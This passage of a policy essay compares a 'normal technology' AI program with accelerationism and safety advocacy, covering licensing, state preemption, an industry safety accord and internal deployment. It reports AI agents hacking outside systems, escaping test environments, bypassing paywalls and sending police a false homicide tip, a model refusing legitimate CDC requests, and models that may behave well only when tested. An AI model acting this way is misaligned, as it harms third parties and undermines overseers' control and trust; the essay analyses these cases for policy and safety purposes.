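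Amodei thinks people who equate regulation with concentrated power underestimate how much fair procedures can spread power. He compares such procedures to formal courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice. The California ruling supports him, because the judge could compare the government's evidence with the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The ruling in Washington shows that a law may do little to restrain officials if judges defer to them on national security. A licensing law would have to state what evidence justifies a refusal and give the company a hearing first, or it could make this kind of pressure easier to apply.

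### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In 2023, the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that examines this criticism, cites a similar Washington Post article that called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk." The criticism depends on the claim that frightening stories about the future make people care less about present harms, such as biased hiring software.

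Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The samples were balanced by sex and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

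Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

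The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
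| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
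| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. Six of the seven changes in the ratings for immediate harm were also increases, including the only significant one. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in how much immediate harms seemed to matter, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The uncorrected P-value implies that the third experiment's result for impact is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This can't exclude a small distraction effect, but it makes one as large as 0.42 points unlikely.

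The experiments are a limited guide to policy because participants read a few headlines once, which is weak evidence about the effects of years of coverage. The control group had also lived through the 2023 debate about extinction, so any lasting distraction would have affected everyone in the sample, and comparing the groups could miss it.

A legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on hiring software, although a person can worry about both. Agencies also have limited budgets and staff. Testing whether concern about catastrophe diverts these resources would require counting hearings, bills, inspectors and research grants before and after that concern rose, and ruling out other causes. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect on time while its rules for hiring software were delayed. This looks like distraction, but the EU gave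 other reasons for the delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor say it would be good if fear of AI persuaded governments to spend more on neglected dangers such as pandemics, but they object when governments treat those dangers as AI problems and put AI-specific measures first. President Trump's June order mixed the two approaches by combining reviews of frontier models with help for poorly defended hospitals and utilities.

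### Whether distrust of users makes AI more powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that attempts to prevent a dangerous superintelligence could help create one. They describe nonproliferation as a mindset as well as a policy. Control over an AI system can rest with governments, model developers, application developers, the organizations that deploy it, or individual users. People with the nonproliferation mindset place control as high on this list as possible, while people who favor resilience usually place it near the bottom.

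Suppose a nurse asks an AI system what dose of a drug would be fatal. A hospital that controls its own system could allow nurses to ask such questions. A developer that doesn't trust hospitals to decide might instead train the model to assess each request. This would require information about who is asking and why, so the developer might give the model access to patient records and the nurse's earlier requests. The developer might also prevent the hospital from changing the model's behavior. The model would then have more information and authority, so a fault in it could do more damage.

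Narayanan and Kapoor think such choices amount to superintelligence "in the sense of power," because the choices give AI systems more autonomy, resources and organizational ability. They also warn about large groups of AI agents that a developer controls and that work alongside ordinary organizations instead of inside them.

Skeptics support the argument with examples of design choices, but don't measure how often safety concerns lead to those choices. The California court's findings about Anthropic provide a little, mixed evidence. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. This illustrates the drawback of having a developer decide centrally what is safe. But Anthropic fixed the problem by adapting the model to the agency's work. Its version for national security users has a monitor that can't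 intervene, and Anthropic can't see the monitor's risk scores. Anthropic, though very worried about catastrophe, had therefore given a trusted customer more control.

Commercial motives can also explain much of the access that AI systems receive. A company has reason to connect an agent to a customer's email even if it doesn't fear terrorists, because the customer will pay for the convenience. A useful test would compare how much access different developers give their models for the same task. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers that worry a lot about catastrophe should give more than those that don't.

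The skeptics' list of measures also includes some that don't fit the mechanism they describe. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, for example, gives it no new autonomy or access. Many other safety measures, such as confining a model to an isolated computer, directly reduce its power. The criticism is most persuasive when developers rely on a model's own judgment to keep users from doing harm.

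### If the skeptics are wrong

Following skeptics' advice could also do harm. If a government rejected a licensing rule that would have prevented an engineered pandemic, people would die as a result. The government might then adopt the emergency powers that skeptics fear, with much less care than it would have taken before the disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn that policymakers who don't invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that are "more onerous and less effective."

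Some of these mistakes are easier to correct than others. A legislature can repeal a licensing requirement or break up a company, but it can't bring back people who have died. However, either side's mistakes could be permanent, because a company or government that has gained too much power may use it to prevent correction, and an authoritarian government can last for generations.

Safety advocates also reply that the laws they have won in the United States, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mostly require transparency. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for frontier regulation likewise treats reducing uncertainty as arguably the main task for now. Transparency laws can impose unnecessary paperwork, but they don't let an official choose which companies may build AI.

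This is a good defense of the existing laws but not of those now being proposed. Amodei now wants the government to be able to block training and releases, and argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Skeptics can reasonably judge that proposal by the powers it would create rather than by how mild SB 53 is.

The executive branch took the harshest American measures of 2026 under existing powers, not under either kind of safety law. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and suspended Fable 5. Whether or not Congress also creates a licensing requirement, it could limit those powers by requiring published standards, a prior hearing and full court review whenever officials restrict a model.

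## How the program differs from deregulatory accelerationism

Deregulatory accelerationism is the position that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that governments should remove or block most rules for it. Much of the case against catastrophe-driven policy would also appeal to accelerationists, who oppose licensing and pauses as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The two positions are therefore easy to confuse, but they differ on most of what else a government should do and on why AI would do any good.

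### The alliance against SB 1047

Confusing the program with deregulatory accelerationism was understandable in 2024, when AI companies, academics and open-source advocates all opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. The companies would have had to pay to comply with it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the academics thought the state was overstepping its authority. Open-source advocates had reason to fear any duty that continued after a model's release, because a developer can't monitor or recall a model once other people have downloaded its weights.

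The two positions shared some vocabulary. The investor Martin Casado asked for evidence of marginal risk, and so did Narayanan and Kapoor. But Narayanan and Kapoor would get that evidence through a new rule requiring companies to report failures.

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 satisfied all the bill's opponents, but they had much less reason to agree about what should come next. A scholar who had objected to SB 1047 as overreach could support SB 53, the disclosure law that followed, while an accelerationist would see it as another burden.

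### What technology does by itself

In a 2023 manifesto, Casado's colleague Marc Andreessen called AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone," referring to the stone that alchemists believed would turn ordinary metal into gold. If AI works like that, a government mainly needs to avoid interfering. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits arrive only after people reorganize their work and institutions, and that governments can help or hinder this reorganization.

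Kapoor and colleagues drew a version of this disagreement as a two-by-two chart in November 2026. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capable model and a changed society, such as regulation, professional norms and organizational inertia.

The top left of the chart contains people who take AI's potential seriously but not the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism and attribute it to many heads of AI companies, citing Amodei's prediction that AI will compress a century's progress into a few years. They also place some of the industry's strongest critics there. An executive who expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease and a critic who expects it to wipe out humanity both think that the outcome depends on the model and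 that hospitals, courts and agencies hardly matter. Such a critic sees slowing the model's development as the main way to keep people safe.

The people at the bottom right treat existing organizations and professions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this group understands the bottlenecks well, but object when it treats protecting the status quo as a goal in itself. One of their examples is a ban on legal advice from AI, which protects people from bad answers but may leave those who can't afford a lawyer without any advice.

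Kapoor and colleagues place their own organization, STABL, among those who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously. A bar association can therefore see their position as accelerationist, while an AI executive can see it as obstructive.

However, the chart is a poor guide to policy. It puts Amodei in the same corner as accelerationist investors, though he wants the government to be able to block dangerous training. Some people who want to slow AI down also care a lot about institutions. Larsen and Dean, for example, would use the year they hope to gain to build more durable safeguards.

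Accelerationists can take some bottlenecks seriously too. The Trump administration's AI policy largely targets state laws, building permits and the supply of electricity. A government can reduce these obstacles by changing a rule, but it can't change the habits of a clinic's staff that way.

### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, also reject technological determinism, but they compare AI to markets and bureaucracies rather than to electricity. Their paper *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, traces today's debate to 1990s science fiction about a "Singularity," when AI would rapidly surpass humans and either destroy or serve them. Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that this idea still shapes the debate. The idea's origin in fiction doesn't make it false, but they also make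 an argument about what AI is.

They think it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They define a social technology as a systematic way of reorganizing relationships among people. A language model creates a relationship between its users and the people who wrote its training texts, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine. The price of a loaf of bread similarly creates an indirect relationship between a shopper and the farmers and truck drivers who helped supply it.

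Comparing AI to bureaucracy leads people to ask who will gain power over whom, whereas comparing it to electrification leads them to ask how fast it will spread. Some bureaucracies have done great harm with people in every office, so keeping AI under human control may solve fewer problems than Narayanan and Kapoor hope. The comparison to bureaucracy also strengthens writers' and publishers' claim to payment, because it treats them as participants in what a chatbot does.

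Farrell and Shalizi think the consequences of AI are impossible to predict, and they want social scientists and computer scientists to work together to study them as they happen. Their view supports gathering evidence, but it doesn't determine which rules a legislature should pass.

Their claim about agents fits a chatbot that summarizes a report better than it fits the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They could reply that the agents were pursuing a test score that people had set. But nobody asked for a break-in, so any explanation has to include how the agents behaved as well as how the company was organized.

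### The two positions plank by plank

The Trump administration has put many accelerationist ideas into official documents. One is the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the president signed on December 11, 2025, and which calls for AI companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." Another is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress released on March 20. David Sacks prepared it with Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, according to DHInsights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

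The administration is not consistently accelerationist. It suspended Fable 5 in June, for example. The table compares its general policy with the normal-technology program.

| Issue | Narayanan and Kapoor | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Sector rules | Existing regulators enforce them; governments add rules as dangerous uses arise | Existing agencies and industry standards; no new federal rulemaking body for AI |
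| Transparency | Duties for developers, reports of failures, protection for whistleblowers | No such duties in the March recommendations; a possible federal disclosure standard that would override state ones |
| Liability | Clearer rules; developers not responsible for every use of their models | States may not penalize developers for other people's crimes involving their models |
| Competition | Prevent concentrated power; supervised negotiations between publishers and AI companies | Publishers may bargain jointly, but Congress should not decide whether AI companies need licenses |
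| Labor and redistribution | Training, stronger safety nets, taxes on AI companies to fund the arts and journalism | Training and research on how jobs are changing |
| State laws | Several regulators instead of one | Override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens," with some exceptions |
| Open models | Keep them available, to spread power and help defenders | Exempt them from the federal review before release |
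| What technology does by itself | Little, until institutions change | A great deal, once governments remove barriers |

Narayanan and Kapoor could endorse the first row's recommendation to rely on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise," but it would use those agencies to support the development and deployment of AI and gives them no new rules to enforce. The main exception concerns children. The White House wants Congress to require AI services to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation if minors are likely to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor would recognize this as regulating a use of AI.

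Suppose an AI company learns that criminals are using its model to defraud pensioners and does nothing. Under the March recommendations, a state could not penalize the company for the criminals' conduct, and the text makes no exception for a developer that knew about it. The state might still use a general consumer protection law, which the recommendations would preserve, and a court would have to decide which principle prevailed. Narayanan and Kapoor object to holding developers responsible for uses they can't foresee, but this company knew about the fraud. The proposed limit also fits awkwardly with Sacks's preference for product liability over government approval, since most US product liability law is state law.

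The two positions partly agree on news publishers. The White House wants Congress to consider letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without breaking antitrust law, which would remove one of the weaknesses Narayanan and Kapoor identify. But the administration believes that training on copyrighted material is legal, and wants to leave that dispute to the courts. Without a duty to negotiate, AI companies could ignore groups of publishers as easily as they now ignore individual ones.

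The recommendations would also stop states from unduly burdening the use of AI for anything "lawful if performed without AI." This resembles the idea that a bank should follow the same lending law whatever software it uses, but automation can change how much harm a lawful activity does. A shop assistant may recognize a regular customer, but a network of cameras that recognizes every customer in every shop in a city is a form of mass surveillance, one of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor fear most. A state that restricted the cameras might have to prove that the burden was not "undue."

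### Overriding state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again trying to get preemption through Congress. The president's order came three weeks later.

A president can't repeal state laws, so the order relies on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the ones it considered "onerous." States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband funding, and agencies had to consider whether they could withhold other grants from states that wouldn't agree to stop enforcing such laws.

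The order singles out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming that it might force models to produce false results. A federal proposal still targeted this law in July 2026, after Colorado had repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

Supporters of preemption have a reasonable argument about cost. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls state AI laws a growing patchwork that is confusing, contradictory and costly. A startup that sells hiring software in 20 states may have to satisfy 20 definitions of an automated decision. Narayanan and Kapoor's own best examples of rules that encouraged adoption, the ESIGN Act and the drone regulations, were both national.

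But those examples worked because the federal government supplied a usable rule. If Congress only removed state laws, a hospital would still not know who pays when an AI system gives bad advice. Preemption would also end some useful experiments. New York City's hiring law has worked badly, but legislators elsewhere have learned a lot from its failures about how to write an audit requirement.

Later proposals offered more federal regulation in return. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*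 that Senate negotiators were working on a stricter bill in September.

| Proposal | What states would lose | What the federal government would add |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 recommendations | Power over AI development, and other laws that impose undue burdens | Protections for children, but no duties for frontier developers |
| June 2026 House draft | Laws targeting the development of AI models, for three years | Large developers must address and disclose catastrophic risks |
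| September 2026 Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models |

Preemption is therefore not deregulatory in itself. Of the three proposals, the House draft fits the normal-technology program best, because it calls for developers to provide information and its limit on states would expire. The Senate draft would give the government a power over models that the accelerationists oppose, as do Narayanan and Kapoor.

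### The September order and accord

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in their Knight Institute essay that differences in vocabulary can hide assumptions, and the new term makes their own assumptions much harder to state. If officials apply it consistently, it covers both a program that reads handwriting on envelopes and the hypothetical system that people fear, and the government no longer has a separate word for the second.

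The same day, the president and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection for frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
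- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it says Congress might eventually turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

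Kapoor has supported audits and independent oversight, so the accord overlaps with the program. The most important difference is that, under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board. A hospital that relies on the model would not see the findings unless the company published them, and no regulator could fine the company for ignoring them.

That weakness was visible on the day of the signing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted that The New York Times had just reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if executives disregard it. An independent board committee might have acted on the warnings, but only if it learned of them and was willing to confront the executives.

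The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signers included the companies that chatbot subscribers had sued eleven days earlier for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Anyone worried about concentrated power would want a public agency at those meetings, or at least published minutes.

The signers disagreed with the president's allies about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which suggests he thought little more was necessary.

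### Whether the difference survives in practice

A critic could accept these distinctions and still argue that they make no practical difference. If officials avoid licensing and pauses but never build the defenses or fund the safety nets, the result would look a lot like accelerationism.

The administration's documents partly support this charge. The December 2025 order sets five deadlines, all for steps that could lead to challenging, penalizing or overriding state laws. At least seven of the 27 recommendations in the March framework do resemble parts of the normal-technology program, including grants for small businesses, open federal data, AI training, and technical help from land-grant universities, which is close to the field services Ding recommends. But none of the seven has a budget or a date. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* notes that the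 framework is not binding and contains no instructions for the executive branch. In EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), Alan Butler, the privacy group's president, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion."

A president can order a lawsuit but needs Congress to provide new money, so the difference in urgency doesn't prove bad faith. But this makes the problem worse for Narayanan and Kapoor, because any government will find it easier to avoid the policies they oppose than to build the defenses they recommend. It can decline to license models without legislation, but securing thousands of hospitals takes years of budgets. By their own standard of robustness, their case against licensing should hold even if the defenses never get built, but it is much weaker in that situation.

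The order's grant condition could even bring the two halves into conflict. If an agency attached the condition to funding for worker training, a state might have to stop enforcing its hiring law to get money to train the people whom hiring software rejects.

One exception is the June order's help for rural hospitals and local utilities. On the day of the accord, Trump also launched America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services. Narayanan and Kapoor might welcome it if its answers were tested more carefully than those of New York City's chatbot.

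Rules that cost the federal government almost nothing are a better test of the charge, because lack of money can't explain opposition to them. In August 2026, the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification," according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The ban targets a harmful use of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor prefer that kind of regulation to licensing models. The administration also wants to stop states from regulating AI development, which would probably block disclosure laws such as SB 53. The normal-technology program would lead to the opposite policy on both kinds of rule.

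Congress could make it harder to adopt only half of the program. It could pass a preemption law that takes effect only after a federal disclosure rule is in force and Congress has funded security improvements for hospitals and local utilities. Companies that want relief from state laws would then have a reason to lobby for the rule and the funding.

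## The objection that frontier development is left ungoverned

Even if Congress adopted the whole normal-technology program, an AI company could train a model far more capable than any on the market and use it to build the next one. The company would have to publish some information about its work, but it wouldn't need permission, and no agency would be responsible for stopping it. Critics consider this the program's most serious gap because they think the greatest danger arises inside AI companies, before there is a product to regulate.

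Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work before, or without, public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, points out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. It worries that a misaligned model could do AI research there until people lose control of its successors, and that a company could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. The second danger should greatly trouble Narayanan and Kapoor, who fear concentrated power more than loss of control over AI.

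METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why testing a model just before its release isn't enough. Such tests suit cars and toys, which mainly put customers at risk. But an AI model can be dangerous before its release because it may already have access to its developer's computers and research.

### Five steps to a disaster

The objection describes a sequence of events. The table lists the steps and the parts of the program that affect each one.

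| Step | Tools in the program | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses a new model in its own work before any product exists | Transparency duties, protection for whistleblowers | The company decides when the model is safe enough to use |
| No sector regulator has authority over that work | None | Sector rules need a hospital, a bank or a car to apply to |
| The model speeds up research on its successor | Measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement | Nobody has to slow down if the measurements look bad |
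| A misaligned model acts before society has adapted | Least privilege, monitoring, circuit breakers | The company chooses its own precautions and checks its own work |
| Defenses outside the company face many failures at once | Software repairs, DNA screening, backup systems | Responders have limited staff, and slow institutions remain exposed |

The first two steps already describe how AI companies work. The other three are partly or wholly forecasts, and the chance that all three come true is the product of each one's chance given that the earlier ones have happened. Someone who gives each a 50 percent chance should put the whole sequence at 12.5 percent, while someone who gives each 10 percent should put it at 0.1 percent. These two people differ by a factor of five on each step and by a factor of 125 on the disaster.

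Breaking the sequence at any point would prevent the disaster. The program focuses mostly on the last step and leaves the earlier ones largely to AI companies, but its own argument for layered defenses is also a reason to act at the earlier steps.

Simultaneous failures are worse than the same number spread over time. An emergency team that can restore one hospital network a week can handle 20 attacks spread over a year. But if 20 copies of the same model each attack a different hospital in the same week, the last hospital will wait more than four months.

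Calling frontier development "ungoverned" is a slight exaggeration. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and to send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. The law gives officials information about internal deployment but no power to delay it. The European Union's AI Act mostly exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market.

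### What happened inside AI companies in 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including an internal research model, had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

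A second disclosure followed on October 9. Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) reported that agents had meddled with government sites during testing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the oddest case. Anthropic had told one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

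The model came to a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. In other cases, Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

A model given a vague task did something nobody wanted. This is ordinary misalignment and does not resemble an attempt to seize power. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable." Monitoring inside AI companies still misses behavior it should catch.

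Ordinary engineering could have prevented the false tip. Anthropic listed what the model must not do, but the list had a gap. Under the principle of least privilege, the company would have allowed a few listed actions, such as reading pages, and blocked everything else.

Anthropic has since taken measures of this kind. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

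Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly point out that none of this took a scientific breakthrough. But Anthropic worries about AI safety more than most companies do, and it still hadn't taken enough precautions beforehand. No regulator could insist on them. The incidents are good evidence for the program's engineering advice, but they are also evidence that companies shouldn't be left to follow it voluntarily.

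In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely. Keeping such a model private protects the public from criminals who might misuse it, but it also means that rules triggered by a release don't apply, even if the company uses the model every day.

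AI is also doing a growing share of the companies' research. OpenAI said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this contribution. The omission may have been innocent, but an outsider trying to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement would want to know about the contribution, and OpenAI disclosed it only as advertising.

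Anthropic publishes more about the danger. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible," and METR independently reviewed their reasoning. In a 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined how a model could tamper with its own developer's systems or decisions, such as by altering the results of safety research.

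Anthropic takes the critics' scenario seriously in these reports, and they are worth having. But the company wrote them itself, and it withheld parts of the 2026 report from the public, though it planned to show those parts to some outside reviewers. In most of the world, companies can choose not to publish such reports.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of a runaway system by separating capability from power, which they define in their Knight Institute essay as the ability to modify one's environment. A model might be capable of designing a bank's entire investment strategy but have the power only to write a memo about it. Loss of control requires that a capable system gain power and then use it against people's interests.

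Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power somehow, so they try to make sure it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent it from getting the power. They borrow most of their methods from fields that already deal with dangerous machines and untrustworthy software:

- Least privilege keeps a system away from data and tools that its task doesn't require.
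- Audits check how well a system does its job, before people rely on it and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring alerts a person when the system departs from its expected behavior.
- Circuit breakers stop the system automatically when it crosses a preset limit, and fail-safes make it default to a harmless state when it malfunctions.
- Reversible actions let people undo what the system has done.

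Narayanan and Kapoor would have simpler, more reliable AI systems monitor the more capable ones, because they don't want a person to approve every action. They expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work, mostly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

Trust would grow in stages. A hospital might first let an AI system draft appointment reminders, then suggest schedules, then change schedules under supervision.

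Least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires, is sensible in a hospital but harder to apply to AI research. A system that helps build the next model may need the training code and many chips, so it would still have a lot of power. The company could split the work among several agents and have people approve changes to the code, but each restriction would slow research that the company is racing to finish.

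AI Futures Project also argues that the obstacles that slow AI adoption in hospitals hardly exist in AI companies, which face little regulation, employ experts and can use a new model immediately. It also thinks the boldest users, not the most cautious, determine how fast AI spreads. In July 2025, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler." It was offline only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions without waiting for it to earn their trust in stages.

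Careful testing also has a statistical limit. If a system completes 1,000 low-stakes tasks without serious misconduct, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious misconduct on such tasks is below about 0.3 percent. But the tester learns very little from this if the system behaves well only when it recognizes a test or has nothing to gain by misbehaving. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they think testers have advantages, such as being able to examine a system's internal workings.

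AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they buy time, but doubts that they would work much beyond that point. It compares cybersecurity with espionage. An ordinary company can trust its own spam filter not to work against it, but an intelligence agency has to consider its employees' loyalty as well as its security measures, because it can't assume that they are all on its side. On this view, a company whose AI systems were much more capable than its staff would be in the agency's position.

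The two sides are closer on how AI research will change. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do a gradually increasing share of it, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. AI Futures Project doesn't expect such a moment either, but it expects capabilities to rise faster, and compares the rise to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

### Forecasting and persuasion

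AI is much easier to control if it isn't far more capable than people who use AI themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions test whether AI has that large a lead in capability. Persuasion matters for control because a system that lacks access to something might talk an engineer into granting it.

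Their reasoning about forecasts depends on irreducible error, the part of a forecaster's error that comes from chance. Suppose the leading candidate in each of many elections has a 70 percent chance of winning. The Brier score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. A forecaster who knows the odds says 70 percent every time and scores 0.21 on average, only 0.01 better than one who always says 60 percent.

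AI Futures Project accepts that there is a limit to how accurately people can forecast, but sees no reason to think they are already near it. It argues that an expert in 1980 would have thought professional pundits had reached the limit. Since then, researchers have identified superforecasters who do better, and the forecasting site Metaculus has found better ways to combine many people's estimates.

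In May 2026, oliviahelens called the two predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified." That was premature for the forecasting prediction, on the evidence of 2025. In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of the best model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute extrapolated that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Even a tie wouldn't refute the prediction, which says only that AI won't be meaningfully better.

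The prediction about persuasion is more doubtful. In a 2025 experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while either a paid human or an AI model tried to influence their answers. The model was more persuasive, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost people part of their bonus. But the human persuaders had no special training, and the losses were small. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized tests with trivial stakes, such as one in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. A strict test would need trained persuaders and painful losses, and an ethics board might well reject it.

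Even if both predictions hold, they don't answer the objection, because the abilities that matter most inside an AI company are programming, hacking and AI research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, didn't have to persuade anyone or predict an election.

oliviahelens also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in the AI then counts as an improvement in the people. Chess is a warning. After losing to a computer in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, which he believed could beat any computer alone. By about 2013, according to oliviahelens, the human partner had become useless.

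Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is unusual because it rewards speed. oliviahelens replies that speed wasn't what made predicting protein shapes hard, and that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent accuracy where people had reached about 40. If researchers at an AI company approve proposals they can no longer evaluate, they are in the position of the chess player's partner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against this kind of automatic approval.

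### Whether AI can do AI research

How quickly internal deployment could become dangerous depends largely on how much AI research AI systems can do. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in a project called CRUX. They obtained two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the papers' research questions to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for chips. Some of the original researchers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would for a conference.

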